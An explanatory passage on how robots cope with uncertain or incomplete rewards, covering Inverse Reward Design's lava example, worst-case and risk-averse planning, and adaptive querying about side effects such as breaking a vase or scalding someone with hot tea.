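Planning for the worst reward that fits the evidence goes back to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will drive over grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. If the robot takes the written reward literally, it may drive into it.

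The remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the places she had in mind. The method assumes that the probability of her writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training world)

where β describes how good she is at writing rewards. There was no lava in the training world, so a true reward that hates lava would have led her to write the same thing as one that ignores it. Both remain plausible, and a robot that plans for the worst case goes round the lava. This worked in a simple grid world, including versions in which the robot had no specific feature for lava. It worked less well when the robot first classified everything it saw as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for one of them.

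Worst-case planning needs a fixed point to measure from, and comparisons don't provide one. If reward B were 10 higher for every handover, it would predict the same answers, but the three handovers would score 10, 9 and 4 under B. Their worst cases would be 0, 1 and 2, all under reward A, so the "cautious" robot would choose the fast handover. The table avoids this by setting the slow handover to zero under both rewards. Of the fixed points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested, average behaviour in the training world worked best. Using the starting position makes a robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure.

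They also point out that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, along with bad ones. The method can work well only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates. If none of the arm's candidate rewards penalizes a scald more than a slow handover, planning for the worst of them won't protect people from scalds.

#### What newer robot work adds

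One improvement is to average over the worst cases instead of planning for only the single worst one. *RCSP* (2026), a method for robots that move among obstacles, samples possible futures and averages over the riskiest fraction of them. The paper argues that a single unlikely future would otherwise determine every command, so the robot might brake, hesitate or take long detours even though most futures are safe. *RCSP* deals with uncertain events rather than uncertain rewards, but the same calculation produces the "worst 30%" column in the table.

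Another way to catch errors is to get evidence about danger from people's ordinary behaviour. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns from videos of people which areas they avoid and where they take detours. A robot arm might learn from such videos that people carry full mugs differently from empty ones, which would make reward B more plausible before anyone had compared two spills.

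Bakshi and Bose's rule is also a form of worst-case planning, but it doesn't need a list of candidates. It guards against every possible error of a given spread, including errors nobody has imagined. However, someone has to estimate that spread for the robot's current situation, and an estimate made with empty mugs may be far too low for full ones.

### Asking about side effects

A robot can also ask directly about harms that its reward leaves out. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that knows how to reach its goal but not that it shouldn't break a vase on the way. The method learns a separate penalty for such side effects and adds it to the task's reward.

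The robot first groups similar situations, such as "vase on a carpet" and "vase on a hard floor", and asks the person about a few from each group. It then asks more questions in the groups where the answers differed most from its predictions. This uses the person's patience where the robot is most wrong about side effects, whereas questions about situations along the shortest path to the goal could miss many side effects.

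The robot also chooses how to ask, taking into account how much effort each kind of answer requires and how likely the person is to give it. The person might approve or reject an action, correct it, demonstrate a safe one, or say how bad the side effect would be. Corrections prevented side effects with the fewest answers but required constant supervision. Comparisons were less effective, partly because the robot marks the action the person prefers as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. If both would break a vase, it still learns that the preferred one is acceptable.

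In simulations, the method caused about as little harm as the best alternatives, or less. In a task where a robot had to cross a city without damaging grass, avoiding side effects raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36 to 49, close to the 51 of a robot that knew all the penalties in advance.

A program simulated the feedback in three of the four test tasks. The fourth, the video game Freeway, used recordings of how real people had played and where they had looked. The method assumes that people's answers are accurate, although people often miss unsafe events. It also initially assumes that no action has side effects, which is unsafe for an arm handing over a mug of hot tea. An engineer could reverse that assumption and have the arm treat each new kind of handover as harmful until someone says otherwise. The grouping would still depend on features that the engineer chose. If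 those features don't include how full the mug is, full and empty mugs fall in the same group, and the arm may ask only about the empty ones.
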